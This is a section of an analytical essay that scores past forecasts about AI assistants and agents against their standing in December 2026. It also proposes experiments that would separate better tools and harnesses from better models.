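### How earlier forecasts have done

Several forecasts about assistants are specific enough to score, at least partly. Besides those already mentioned, there is one that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wrote on his blog in November 2023. A LessWrong post from late 2025 contains another, about the AI companies' plans, and Patel's interview with the Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken contains two more.

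| Forecast | Due | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra and Piper: systems built on GPT-4-class models become much more useful | 2028 | Undecided |
| Colberg: five upgrades make a personal assistant | No date | All five exist |
| Gates: people tell one assistant what they want instead of using separate apps | November 2028 | Far off |
| Aschenbrenner: an AI that joins a company like a remote worker | 2027 | Possible, with much better models than GPT-4 |
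| LessWrong: AI companies put off serious business integrations | No date | Hard to score |
| Douglas: programming agents do close to a junior engineer's day of work | Mid-2026 | Right |
| Douglas and Bricken: a reliable agent does a person's taxes | End of 2026 | Probably wrong |

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra and Piper said only that such progress by 2028 "wouldn't be surprising". METR's extra tools added a statistically insignificant 8 points to GPT-4's score in 2024, which is slight evidence against their claim, but few people have built anything for GPT-4 since. The phrase "GPT-4 tier" also leaves a loophole, because a small recent model may match GPT-4 on tests and be far more useful as an agent solely because its developer used newer training methods.

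Colberg's forecast was the best. The essay proposed having a computer run the model every five minutes to check for unfinished tasks. OpenClaw's "heartbeats" work the same way, but every half hour. One OpenClaw user would have paid 3 cents a check, and at that price Colberg's interval would cost about $260 a month. Colberg expected the design to work at once but thought the models might not be good enough. Models at the time could take in only about 4,000 tokens, less than the length of the essay.

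Colberg's prediction that open-source assistants would become almost universal is holding up less well. Colberg reasoned that people would not give Google or Microsoft a record of their lives, but many have since connected their email to a company's assistant for convenience. However, OpenClaw reached users before Apple's new Siri, which supports Colberg's argument that volunteers can move faster than large companies.

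Gates expected that within five years people would no longer open a separate app for each job. With 23 months left, most people still open one. The features he had in mind are arriving, but his forecast was about everyone's habits, and 80% of ChatGPT's users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in all of 2025.

Aschenbrenner imagined an agent that a company could train like a new employee and leave alone for weeks on a project. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, they would reach two working weeks, or 80 hours, in about May 2027. Agents would complete tasks of that length only 50% of the time, and mainly in software, so they would not be dependable colleagues. Aschenbrenner also thought a model only somewhat better than GPT-4 might be enough for such an agent, which looks wrong.

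The LessWrong post argued that the AI companies were deliberately neglecting office software because it made sense to first build a good AI programmer, which could then write all the integrations almost overnight. The post predicted almost no significant business integrations until AI wrote most of a company's own code, except for products that were a useful way to collect data. In July 2026 Claude became able to send email and change calendars and files in Microsoft 365, which should count as a significant integration. But this may not contradict the forecast, because AI now writes most of the leading companies' code. The forecast is very hard to prove wrong because it has two exceptions and no date.

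Douglas made both forecasts in the same conversation in 2025. By February 2026, a model had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks, well past a junior engineer's day. The tax agent Douglas forecast would search a person's email and shopping orders, chase missing invoices, ask about doubtful expenses and submit the form. The best reported agent fully completes only 41.7% of the long office jobs in OSWorld 2.0, which is not reliable enough for a tax return.

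Patel (2025) bet against that forecast and gave even odds that an agent could do a small business's taxes by 2028. One reason was that a model has to work for perhaps two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, which slows training. Another was the lack of a large collection of recorded computer use to learn from. Patel underestimated progress on short tasks, comparing the computer-use agents of 2025 to GPT-2. Models now do better than people on the usual desktop test. Long tasks have stayed difficult for longer.

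### What a frozen model could do

If models stopped improving, *D* would become infinite, and any lasting gain from a harness would be worth more than waiting, however long. In the best-known dispute about that situation, Douglas and Bricken disagree with Patel, but the two sides hold different things constant.

In Patel's interview *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Douglas argued that existing algorithms are enough to automate white-collar work if companies collect the right data. Bricken expected this to happen even if people had to teach the model every task separately. Douglas agreed that such teaching would be worth the cost, because salaries for white-collar work total far more. He suggested training on recordings of office workers' screens, then using reinforcement learning on results that are easy to judge, such as whether a website stays up and people like it.

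Douglas therefore assumes that the algorithms stay fixed while the weights change constantly. A company could do everything Douglas describes without ever connecting an old model to tools, documents or notes. If the forecast came true, it would be evidence that more training helps, but it wouldn't show whether tools, documents and notes are enough.

Bricken also thought that existing models can do much more than the average user assumes, given the right prompt and tools. One example was ChatGPT's skill at working out where somebody took a photograph. Kelsey Piper, Cotra's co-author, had written a long prompt for this, instructing the model to consider five hypotheses and give each a probability. Bricken thought the prompt mattered a great deal but had not compared results with and without it.

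Patel replied that more data would change office work little unless models could learn on the job. Models do learn within a session. After Patel rewrites one bad paragraph, a model's suggestions for the next one improve. But the lesson is lost when the session ends, and a written summary preserves it badly. Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement it had worked out with Patel because the summary had left out the reason for the change. So Patel's forecast depends on whether notes can replace changes to the weights.

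The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Patel's essay, agreed that huge job losses were unlikely without further progress, but for a different reason. Greenblatt thought light fine-tuning and some reinforcement learning would probably fix Patel's transcripts, but that nobody had turned this into an easy product. Greenblatt argued that something other than an inability to learn on the job was holding models back in most useful work. In software, agents at the time could not match what a person could do in three hours, because they were poor at acting as agents or got confused.

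Greenblatt's explanation has held up well for software. Ordinary training has raised time horizons far beyond three hours, even though the models don't learn from each day's work. Patel's explanation may still be right for an editor who has to learn one person's taste.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still called it "totally wrong" to look at a system like GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all white-collar work. The same discussion defends a forecast of superintelligence by 2030, so Patel's doubts are about what existing models can do, not about AI in general.

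### Tests that would help to settle it

Continuing progress in AI models makes it hard to tell how much better integrations could improve an existing model, because it removes the reason to find out. Developers build for the newest model, so harnesses for old models stop improving. If an old model then performs badly, it may have reached its limit, or people may have stopped working on its harness too early. Comparing versions of a product rarely settles the question, because companies tend to change the model and its connections together, as Apple did with Siri.

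Open models offer a cleaner test because anyone can keep a copy of the weights that nobody can quietly update. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, cites reports that recent open models in a suitable harness make useful programming agents on ordinary home computers and come close to the best closed models of late 2025. Raffel thinks many jobs no longer need a better model. In one example, a programmer asked Claude Fable to fix a simple display bug, and it built a system for running the app and taking screenshots before changing two lines. Raffel suspects that a weaker model with the right tools would have done this better.

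Those reports, however, mix the effects of newer training and better harnesses. A proper test would keep one open model's weights fixed and have several teams build the best harness they could for it every year. Each year's harnesses would be tested on new, private tasks with the same compute budget. The comparison of GPT-4o's scores in two harnesses is a small version of this test, but both harnesses dated from the model's own time. To test Cotra and Piper's claim, somebody could compare how an open model of roughly GPT-4's class, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, performs in a 2024 harness and in the best harness of 2028.

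Measuring the effect of private data and permissions requires a different experiment, in which people with and without the connections use the same model. The Copilot trial, which assigned its assistant at random, came closest to this. A company could repeat the trial for a year with a current agent, switching on the connections for only one of the two groups. The company would also have to measure what people did with the time they saved.
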